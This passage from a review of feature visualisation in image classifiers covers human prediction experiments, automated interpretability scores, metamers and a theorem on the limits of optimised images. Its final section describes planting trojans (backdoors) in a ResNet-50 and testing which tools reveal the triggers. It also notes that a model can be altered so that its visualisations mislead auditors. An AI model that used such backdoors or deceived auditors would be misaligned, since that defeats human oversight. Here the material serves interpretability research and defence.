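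In the second experiment, participants who knew about convolutional networks or had worked with feature visualisation did not do significantly better than the others. Borowski and colleagues also tested the common suspicion that the pictures in publications are unusually good. They compared channels chosen as easy to interpret with channels drawn at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and they did better with photographs than with optimised images on both kinds of channel.

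Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimised images were. A few found them exhausting to interpret, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. When the researchers looked back over individual channels, they were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can pass this test with a wrong idea of what the channel detects. In the earlier example, the channel's top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball. If the channel responds to the ball, someone who thinks it detects dogs will still choose correctly, because the strongly activating query probably shows both. Supporters of optimised images expect them to prevent such mistakes.

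After comments from reviewers and audiences, the same group designed a second task based on this expectation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) start with a photograph that strongly activates a channel. A program covers part of the photograph with a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath, trying every position, and keeps the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants choose which of the two activates the channel more.

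Both queries now show the same scene, so participants have to work out which part of it the channel responds to. Knowing what usually appears in the photographs that activate the channel most strongly is no longer enough. The researchers call this causal understanding, because someone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict what happens when the cause is removed. If one square hides the ball and the other hides the dog's head, a participant who thought the channel detected dogs will now choose wrongly.

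The researchers recruited 323 people online and collected more than 12,000 trials. Their main comparison had five groups of 50 people, and each group saw a different kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine optimised images | 67 to 68% |
| Nine photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 66 to 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
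| None | 60% |

All four kinds of reference image gave significantly better results than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The group without reference images scored 60 per cent, above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so people can partly guess the answer from the photograph alone. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested simple rules that ignore the channel. Choosing the version that leaves the main object visible gives 63 per cent, and so does choosing the version whose square hides the plainer region. People who saw optimised images scored only 4 or 5 points higher than these rules.

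Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Accuracy varied a lot between channels, and one that seemed to respond to yellow and black together was fairly easy. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In some trials the effects were similar, so even a person with a good idea of the feature might have had trouble choosing.

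The result counts against the claim that optimised images are better than photographs at isolating causes. It is less damaging than the first study in one respect, because photographs no longer did better than optimised images. However, the best group scored only 7 or 8 points above the group that saw nothing, so the task had little chance of revealing a difference between the two kinds of image. A single square of fixed size is also a crude tool, since it may cover only half of the important part or hide two things at once.

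### Newer models and less extreme photographs

Both studies used InceptionV1. Zimmermann's group then asked whether larger and newer classifiers have units that are easier to understand. There was some reason to hope so, because under superposition a larger network should need to mix features less.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) applied the original task to 767 units from nine models. The models ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images collected online. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

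Neither larger models nor more training data improved the scores. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent on every model, though slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1. With optimised images, scores tended to fall as the models became more accurate. People scored higher with photographs than with optimised images on every model tested with both.

People scored significantly better with optimised images from a robust ResNet-50, which is trained to keep its answer when someone alters the image slightly, than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. Their scores for the robust model were also higher than for every other model except InceptionV1. Since the nine models differed little when people saw photographs, the gain probably came from clearer optimised images rather than simpler units. Photographs were still far more helpful than optimised images,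 even for the robust model.

The most serious finding is that people did much worse when the query photographs were less extreme. The researchers tested this for an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions. At the first step, the stronger query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Such a photograph activates the unit more than 99 per cent of ImageNet does, although over ten thousand others activate it more strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with optimised images. The researchers did not test optimised images at the harder levels.

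They considered whether the test was unfair because a unit might have a separate cluster of very strong activations, in which case the reference images might illustrate one behaviour and the queries another. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no such cluster. But what a unit responds to can still change as its activation falls smoothly, particularly if the unit is polysemantic. In either case, people who had seen only extreme images could say little about the unit's response to the great majority of photographs. Optimised images are usually more extreme than any photograph, so they are unlikely to tell people more about those responses.

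### Objections to the experiments

The queries are natural photographs, which may seem to give other photographs an unfair advantage over optimised images. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. They added that supporters of optimised images had argued that these images should show more precisely what a unit responds to, because they aren't limited to natural photographs. If so, that precision should help people predict responses to photographs.

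This evidence counts against using optimised images to explain a classifier's everyday behaviour, but it doesn't settle whether people are learning about the unit or matching pictures that look alike. The strong references and the strong query come from the same small group of extreme photographs, so they may resemble each other in many ways that the unit ignores. The occlusion task removes most of this advantage, and in that task photographs did no better than optimised images. The experiments also provide little evidence about inputs unlike any photograph, such as a deliberate attack on a classifier, where an optimised image could be the better guide.

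Another objection is that the Tübingen studies tested only one way of making optimised images, the 2017 method and close adaptations of it. The settings for that method had mostly been tuned on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledged this and automatically adjusted two of the most important settings for each model, how long the search runs and how strongly it favours variety. They also declined to use a published procedure for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, because they could not justify one of its steps. The decline in scores for newer models may therefore partly reflect worse optimised images. Poor settings can't explain the results for InceptionV1, though. The method worked best on that model, and photographs still did better than optimised images in the original comparison.

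Fel and colleagues tested a different method, MACO, with their own occlusion task. Like the 2017 method, MACO treats an image as a sum of waves, but it fixes the strength of each wave at the average for natural photographs and lets the search change only how the waves line up. The researchers used three classifiers and 19 output classes, including "peacock" and "broccoli". They analysed answers from 174 people, some of whom saw MACO images, some of whom saw images made with the 2017 method, and some of whom saw no reference images.

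They also had to change where the squares were placed after a pilot with 42 people. In the pilot, the square that did the least harm often fell on the background, and participants without any reference images were right 83 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, that square covered another object or a different part of the same object, which made it a stricter test of whether people knew which part mattered.

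MACO images helped significantly. Compared with seeing nothing, they raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.92, or by 0.69 when a mask hid the less important parts of the picture. Someone who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 79 per cent of the time with the unmasked images and 75 per cent with the masked ones. Images made with the 2017 method did not help significantly, so the conclusions about that method don't apply to every kind of optimised image.

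However, Fel and colleagues did not include a group that saw photographs, so their experiment does not show whether MACO images work as well as photographs. They also studied only output units. A participant who recognises a peacock in the reference images can choose the version with more of the peacock showing. Participants could rarely do this for hidden units, because few of them correspond to something with a familiar name.

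### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units with human participants would cost about $25,000, and they released their data partly so that others could build an automatic substitute. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, a 2023 paper by David Klindt and colleagues, had already used data from the Tübingen experiments for a similar purpose. Klindt then joined two of the Tübingen researchers to automate the forced-choice task itself in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024).

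Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to rate how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a query q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = (average similarity of q to E⁺) − (average similarity of q to E⁻).

If q⁺ is the correct answer and q⁻ the wrong one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

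where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small sample of the human data. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries.

For example, suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.30 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.05, a difference of 0.35. With α = 6, the program has an 89 per cent chance of being right. If the two queries were equally similar to both sets, it would have a 50 per cent chance, the same as guessing.

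The scores' correlation with human accuracy was 0.98 across models and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.82 across units, because each human score comes from some 30 people and is noisy. They then used the program to pick the units in two models that should be easiest and hardest, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard.

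This success also supports the suspicion about matching. The program only measures overall resemblance between pictures, without identifying what a unit detects, yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the human data allow. People may reason differently and arrive at similar results, but a high score in the original task isn't good evidence that a person or program has identified the feature.

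Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Their references were mainly photographs, so the scores mostly reflect how easily units can be understood from the natural images that activate them most. InceptionV1 scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, while wider layers tended to score higher. Superposition would predict the result for width, though width may be correlated with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

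They also tracked a ResNet-50 through training. Its average score rose steeply during the first pass through the data, then declined as the classifier became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours and later replaces them with more complex ones. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its randomly weighted units respond to colour. Those units are easy to predict even though they have learned nothing. A high score therefore shows that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, but not that the unit does anything useful.

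Other automatic measures don't agree on which units are understandable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied features from sparse autoencoders trained on image models. A language model described each feature from captions of image patches, and a language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A user study supported the score, but the score did not correlate with established measures of interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with one another. A high score requires a description that works on new images, including random ones, which is closer to what people usually mean by knowing what a unit detects. But errors in the captions also lower the score.

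### Human tests in 2025 and 2026

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of newer optimised images. Its method changes an image until the activations in several layers are distributed as they are for a set of real photographs, rather than maximising the chosen unit's activation. Activations that matter to that unit get more weight. For a hidden unit, the photographs are crops that activate it strongly.

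In the first of two studies, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of strongly activating photographs, and described other images in their own words. VITAL images did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most informative result, because participants had no label to guide them. The study used a text model to measure how similar each description was to the true class, and the typical similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The ratings against photographs are weaker evidence, because VITAL is designed to imitate such photographs.

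The second study followed the occlusion protocol with 42 people and a ResNet-50.

| Method | Hidden units | Class units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95% | 100% |
| MACO | 89% | 93% |
| 2017 method | 87% | 90% |

These scores are much higher than those in the 2021 occlusion study, even for the 2017 method. The questions may have been easier. A control group that saw no reference images would have shown whether they were, but Görgün and colleagues report none. They tested only nine hidden units and four class units. The percentages for the class units are consistent with 42 answers per method. If that is the correct number, VITAL led MACO by three answers.

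They also do not report a group that saw photographs. That comparison matters even more for VITAL than for earlier methods, because VITAL already needs suitable photographs to make its images. If people do just as well with the photographs alone, the optimised image adds nothing for this purpose. It might still be useful if the weighting removes background that misleads people, such as grass behind a bird's beak. An occlusion test with both photographs and optimised images as references could show whether it does.

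*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested people on single neurons and on features spread across many neurons, such as those a sparse autoencoder finds. The first version of the paper, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), concluded that the spread-out features are the better basis for understanding a network. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel had found no systematic difference in their automatic score between a model's original units and sparse-autoencoder features, in what they called an exploratory analysis. Cammarata's case for single neurons makes it more important to resolve this disagreement, but a test that people can pass by matching similar pictures is poorly suited to doing so.

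Some of the same researchers have since used tasks other than choosing between two photographs. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to predict where in a new image a feature would respond, and separately to describe what the feature represents. Colin, Oliver and Serre also used the location task in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (2026), giving participants a feature visualisation together with maps of the important pixels. Participants found features from models trained without labels, and from large general-purpose models, consistently harder to predict than features from models trained with labels. Because they saw the visualisations and the maps together, it is unclear how much the visualisations contributed to their accuracy.

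## Whether networks process optimised and natural images alike

The experiments with human participants measured how well people could predict a unit's responses, but did not explain why optimised images were often less helpful than photographs. One possible reason is that the network processes the two kinds of image differently. An optimised image and a photograph of a cat can both produce a high "cat" score while activating different intermediate units. The optimised image would then be a poor guide to how the network recognises cats in photographs.

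In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether InceptionV1 processes optimised and natural images alike. They also proved a theorem about how little one can infer about a function from its highest and lowest points alone.

### The similarity check

Geirhos and colleagues used output units because each one has a known function, which is to recognise one class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each with the 2017 method, and took these steps:

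1. Run an optimised image through InceptionV1 and record the activations in each of its 138 layers and sub-layers.
2. Do the same for photographs of the same class and of other classes, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. In each layer, correlate the optimised image's activations with those of photographs of its class.
4. Correlate photographs of the class with one another, and with photographs of other classes.
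5. Rescale the result so that 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

They estimated that comparing every class with every other would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample of the possible comparisons. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, puts a layer's activations in order of size for each image and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If r is the correlation between optimised images and photographs of their class, the rescaled score is

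(r − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_same and r_diff are the correlations between photographs of the same class and of different classes.

For example, suppose a layer has only five units.

| Image | Activations of the five units | Correlation with the first cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 | |
| Second cat photograph | 7, 9, 5, 3, 1 | 0.9 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 0.5 |
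| Optimised "cat" image | 50, 90, 70, 10, 30 | 0.6 |

The optimised image scores (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25, so it is only slightly more like a cat photograph than the aeroplane is. Its activations are about ten times larger, but this doesn't affect the score, which depends only on their order.

In InceptionV1, the score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Where the score was near 0, an optimised image for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated things were. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern. Some rise near the end was almost inevitable, because the search raises the class's output and the last layers feed directly into it.

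An anonymous reviewer asked whether the optimised images scored low because they are unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recalculated the two reference points with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same 1,000 classes, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15 per cent less accurate. NINCO shows only things outside those classes. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same class resembled one another more than optimised images resembled their class, except in the last few layers. A modest change in the kind of photograph therefore can't explain the result. But the researchers acknowledge that optimised images may be much further from the training data than NINCO is.

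### What a score near zero means

Two sets of activations can still be correlated when their score is 0. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) measured the unscaled correlations in InceptionV1 between single photographs and the average activations for a class. The correlation was 0.50 for photographs of the class and 0.40 for photographs of other classes. On these figures, the whole scale from 0 to 1 covers a gap of about 0.1. They also found that these correlations stay close together for most of the network and separate sharply only near the end, so the rescaled score magnifies small differences in the earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where the gap was below 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

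Differences in layout may also lower the correlation, which compares activations position by position (802,816 activations in the largest layer). Two images with the same features in different places can therefore have a low correlation. A photograph usually shows one subject against a background, whereas an optimised image often repeats the same eye or feather across the whole picture. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the low score comes from layout.

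A network can process an optimised image differently from natural images without the image being misleading. Suppose a "cat" unit adds up signals for fur, ears and whiskers. An image filled with whiskers would produce very different activations from any cat photograph, but someone who concluded that the unit uses whiskers would be right. They would be wrong only if they concluded that whiskers are what usually activates it.

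Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad claim to base on ten output units of one network and one way of making the images, and they note that other networks might give different results. The check does show that researchers can't simply assume that a network processes optimised and natural images along the same route. Both readings of neuron 4e:55 rely on that assumption, but the check did not test hidden units such as 4e:55, so it is still open whether the assumption holds for them.

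A high score would not guarantee that viewers interpret a unit correctly. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass, an optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer would still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Images designed to pass the check

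Tagade and Rumbelow, of Leap Laboratories, wrote their paper in reply to an earlier version of *Don't trust your eyes*. They argued that the low scores came from the 2017 method, and modified it to adjust pixels directly instead of Fourier waves. Their program first produces an image to which the network assigns about the same probability for every class, then raises the target logit while penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also applies much larger random changes than the 2017 method, including rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image.

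They tested 11 randomly chosen classes on two networks. In InceptionV1, their images had an average correlation of 0.56 with the class average, compared with 0.50 for photographs of the class. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, the figures were 0.54 and 0.50. On the scale that Geirhos and colleagues used, the InceptionV1 result is about 1.6. For three ResNet-18 classes, including "flute", images made with the 2017 method scored between 0.22 and 0.33, below the average of 0.41 for photographs of other classes.

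These results show that optimised images don't have to score low. But an image can score above 1 without being more natural than a photograph. Every photograph has peculiarities, such as an unusual background, which disappear when the activations of 100 photographs are averaged. An image with only typical features can therefore be closer to that average than any real photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow also used the check to choose their settings. They tried 125 combinations of random changes on the "goldfish" class in ResNet-18 and kept the one with the highest similarity. The other classes and InceptionV1 are a fair test of whether those settings also work there, but a high score is weaker evidence of a good explanation when researchers have selected for it.

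They also used their images to make two predictions, which they tested on photographs. The image for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns less often on darker-skinned people. With 50 photographs for each group, accuracy was 72.5 per cent for lighter-skinned people and 60 per cent for darker-skinned people. This difference could easily be due to chance with so few photographs. The image for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, showed a much fainter face, which suggested that adding a face would make the network mistake a mortarboard for a gown. Accuracy was 92.3 per cent for mortarboards without faces and 70.5 per cent for those with faces, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. Experiments like these support a reading of an image better than its similarity score does.

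The images could still leave out things the network had learned. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), Tagade and Rumbelow later stopped maximising the logit because stronger features tended to obscure subtler ones when they did.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes a different approach, starting from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. The program looks for the image x that maximises

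f(x) − λ‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖,

where f is the chosen score, A is the set of activations in a layer, usually an early one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the image's activations close to those of the photograph. With a moderate λ, the images for a class correlated with its photographs even more strongly than the photographs correlated with one another. With λ at zero, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary optimised images.

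A high score is less surprising here, because the search starts with natural activations and the penalty discourages it from moving away from them. Görgün and colleagues likewise build similarity to photographs into their method. *Feature Accentuation* itself cautions that realistic images don't guarantee a good explanation, and gives an example of how they can mislead. Altering a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score changes the picture considerably. A viewer might think that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana, although "school bus" was among the lowest-scoring classes for the original photograph.

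The paper also reports a small test in which people predicted responses related to a photograph that activated a feature in an unusual way. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with top natural examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuated images, but they improved accuracy by only about 8 percentage points over no explanation.

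### Inputs that match inside the network but not to people

The similarity check starts with images that have a high class score and compares their internal activations with a photograph's. Researchers can also do the reverse, creating an image that reproduces a photograph's internal activations and then looking at it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this for networks that process images and sounds in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In perception research, where the term comes from, a metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks the same to people. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network.

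Such inputs exist because networks discard information. If one stage kept only the sum of two pixels, the inputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would be metamers, and every later stage would respond to them identically. Discarding information is useful when it lets a network recognise a cat in any position or light. The experiment tested whether networks discard the same information that people do.

To make a metamer, the program starts with random noise and changes it by gradient descent until the network's activations at the chosen stage match those for a photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the match was much closer than between random pairs of natural inputs and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same class. Because each stage in these networks depends only on the one before, every stage after the chosen one also matches, but earlier stages can differ.

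People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. For all ten standard image networks in the main experiments, people recognised fewer images as the program matched later stages, and their accuracy was near chance for the last stages. Many of these images looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as reliably as the original photographs. Results were similar for image networks trained without labels and for two speech networks, where people tried to identify a spoken word.

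This makes high similarity in the late layers less reassuring. A late-stage metamer of a cat photograph would score about 1 on the scale of Geirhos and colleagues from that stage onwards, even if it looked like static. A high score across all layers is a stricter requirement, but an image that meets it may be little more than a photograph, because early-stage metamers closely resemble the photographs they match.

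Feather and colleagues used no regulariser in their main experiments because one would hide differences between networks and people. When they added a smoothness penalty for one network, people recognised more of its metamers, but still far fewer than the natural images. Training a network to resist small deliberate changes to its input helped more than the penalty did. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Even for the networks trained to resist deliberate changes, people recognised late-stage metamers less reliably than photographs.

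Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Feather and colleagues concluded that much of the mismatch comes from peculiarities of the individual network rather than from the demands of recognising objects. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Late-stage metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but matching several networks at once, by switching between them every few steps, could produce natural-looking, recognisable images.

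The search also affects what the metamers look like, because many different inputs may match at a late stage and the program finds only some of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to find images that a network's late layers treat much like a given photograph. These images were further from the photograph than metamers were, but other networks recognised them far more often. The noise-like metamers are therefore real examples of what a network fails to distinguish, but they may not be typical. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) has since extended the metamer method to networks whose inputs are graphs (sets of items and the links between them).

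### What the highest and lowest points reveal

The similarity check concerns particular images, and a better search might improve them. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues concerns the limits of even a perfect search. Suppose a unit's response is a function f, and all pixel values and responses lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds the input with the lowest response, the input with the highest, and the two responses themselves:

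Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max).

A viewer uses these to predict f(x) for other inputs. The theorem applies to any prediction rule, with error defined as the largest over all inputs. Its assumptions favour feature visualisation in one way, because they include finding the global peak, and a real search usually finds only a local one.

One rule does not use the images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. The response never leaves that range, so the prediction is off by at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is a network function with exactly the same Φ for which the rule is off by at least half the range on some input.

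Two increasing functions of a single number show why:

f(x) = x^100 and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^100.

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a perfect search returns the same result for each. But between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, f is below 0.0001 and g is above 0.9999. Any rule that uses the search result to guess a value in this range must make the same guess for both functions. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by almost 0.5 for both, and a guess of 0.3 is closer for f but wrong by about 0.7 for g. The viewer can't even tell from the search result whether the response at x = 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

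The proof uses a similar pair of functions, both made of straight lines, that a neural network can compute exactly. One function stays at the minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max, then climbs to the maximum. The other reaches the maximum by the halfway point and stays there.

### What a viewer would need to know about the function

Geirhos and colleagues then worked out whether knowing more about the function would help. Their results for ten kinds of function are as follows.

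| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they predict its value, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some training data as well as possible | No | No |
| It has a known limit on its steepness | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of flat or sloping straight pieces | No | No |
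| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it curves only upwards | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means there is no guarantee, so a viewer may still be right about a particular unit. Some of these answers also do not rule out partial help. For convex functions, the researchers proved only that the largest error can be at least a quarter of the range, instead of half.

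A steepness limit restricts how a function can rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If its slope can't exceed 1, it has to be a straight line, and the viewer knows every value. If its slope can reach 2, both functions in the proof are possible, and at x = 0.5 one is 0 and the other is 1. Geirhos and colleagues link low steepness to robust classifiers, which are less sensitive to small input changes. This fits the earlier finding that people did better with optimised images from a robust ResNet-50, though the theorem doesn't show that robustness caused the improvement.

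The result for weighted sums is more surprising, because these are such simple functions. Take an image with two pixels, a and b, and a unit that computes

f = wa + (1 − w)(1 − b),

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. Whatever w is, the response is lowest at (0, 1), where it is 0, and highest at (1, 0), where it is 1. But the response to (1, 1) is w, which could be anything in between. The optimised images show that the unit prefers a bright first pixel and a dark second one, but not how much each matters.

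A penalty can supply the missing information. In the earlier two-pixel example, the first penalty gave an optimised input with pixel values proportional to the unit's weights, whereas a cap on brightness did not. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that regularisation could make weighted sums predictable. The viewer would have to know that the function is a weighted sum and which penalty the program used.

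They also tested whether more nearly linear units are easier for people to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the search from photographs that activated the unit strongly and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to score higher in the forced-choice experiments (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path deviated from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, which seems right because only one of the two measures supports the idea.

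### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem shows that misleading functions exist, but not how often training produces them. Even the row about training data doesn't answer this, because for any function in the proof, the proof constructs a set of examples that a network would fit best by learning exactly that function. Networks trained on ImageNet, a fixed collection of photographs, may seldom contain such functions.

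Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that they did not need bizarre counterexamples, because theirs are simple functions that ordinary training could learn. Showing how often such functions occur would require knowing which functions training on realistic data tends to produce, which they describe as a large open problem.

People's above-chance results in the forced-choice experiments are compatible with the theorem. Their way of reading optimised images may suit most of the units that training produces, but they can't tell from the image whether a particular unit is one of those. The experiments also used photographs with extreme activations, whereas the theorem requires good predictions for every possible input, so a rule that worked for nearly all photographs but failed badly on one strange image would not meet it.

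The same reasoning applies to the main alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues write that their result extends to top natural examples, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere. Tagade and Rumbelow make a similar point about test-set accuracy, since two models can agree on every test image and disagree on a new one. The theorem is therefore a reason not to rely on any small set of inputs alone, but it gives no reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

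Someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its ordinary behaviour hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation.

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful. On their conference poster, they recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. The noodle test, which used ordinary photographs for confirmation, followed this pattern. In the paper, they also recommend looking at dataset examples alongside the optimised images, and running the similarity check on any new method for making them. For stronger guarantees, they suggest either moving away from maximising activations or building networks with a simpler, known structure, so that the person reading the image starts with more information about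 the function.

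## Classifiers with planted flaws as a test with known answers

Ordinary networks come with no record of what each neuron is supposed to detect, so researchers have no known answer to check optimised images against. This is why they could disagree about neuron 4e:55 for years. The forced-choice experiments avoided this problem by asking people to predict responses, but people can pass such a test with a mistaken idea of the feature.

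Another approach is to plant a flaw in a network and see whether people can find it. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a false association deliberately trained into a network. For example, a network might classify photographs that contain a fork as "cicada". The fork is the trigger and "cicada" is the target class. If a person looks at optimised images for "cicada" and names the fork, they have learned something true about the network from the images.

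*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing interpretability methods on models with known explanations, and mentions two ways to make them. Researchers can convert a simple program directly into a network's weights, or train a network to follow an explanation chosen in advance. Both are more thorough than planting a trojan, which gives researchers only one known association and leaves the rest of the network as obscure as before.

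### Twelve trojans in one classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained 12 trojans into a ResNet-50. They picked the target classes at random and chose triggers that most people would recognise. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. There were four trojans of each kind:

- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley emoji or a clownfish. They produced the target class 92 to 98 per cent of the time.
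- Style trojans respond when a program redraws the whole photograph in a certain texture, such as elephant skin or wood grain. They worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an object that is really in the scene: a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a doughnut. They worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

The researchers compared nine ways of making images that might reveal the trigger. Four were forms of feature visualisation. These four methods optimised images either for the target class's output unit or for ten hidden units that strongly influence it. They represented each image either as Fourier waves or with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

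The other five methods came from research on attacks and defences. TABOR, a trojan detector, looks for a small pattern that makes the classifier predict the target class. The adversarial-patch method optimises a patch that has this effect when pasted into many different photographs. Two more methods use an image generator to make such patches, one by adjusting the generator's internal activations and the other by adjusting the generator itself. SNAFUE searches a large collection of real images for those that activate the network similarly to the generator's patches.

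For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. The averages in this table for each kind of trojan are calculated from Casper and colleagues' results for each trigger.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
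|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Hidden units, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Class unit, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Class unit, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
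| Images from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

### Which triggers people recognised

The Fourier version of feature visualisation, which most researchers had used since 2017, did no better than guessing. Switching to a CPPN raised the score for the class unit from 12 to 37 per cent, and 97 per cent of people recognised the smiley emoji. The network and the target were the same in both cases, so whether people saw the trigger depended heavily on how the program represented the image.

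A plain search may also draw a cicada instead of the trigger, since that may be the most direct way to raise the "cicada" score. The image would accurately show what raises the score, but it would count as a failure in this test.

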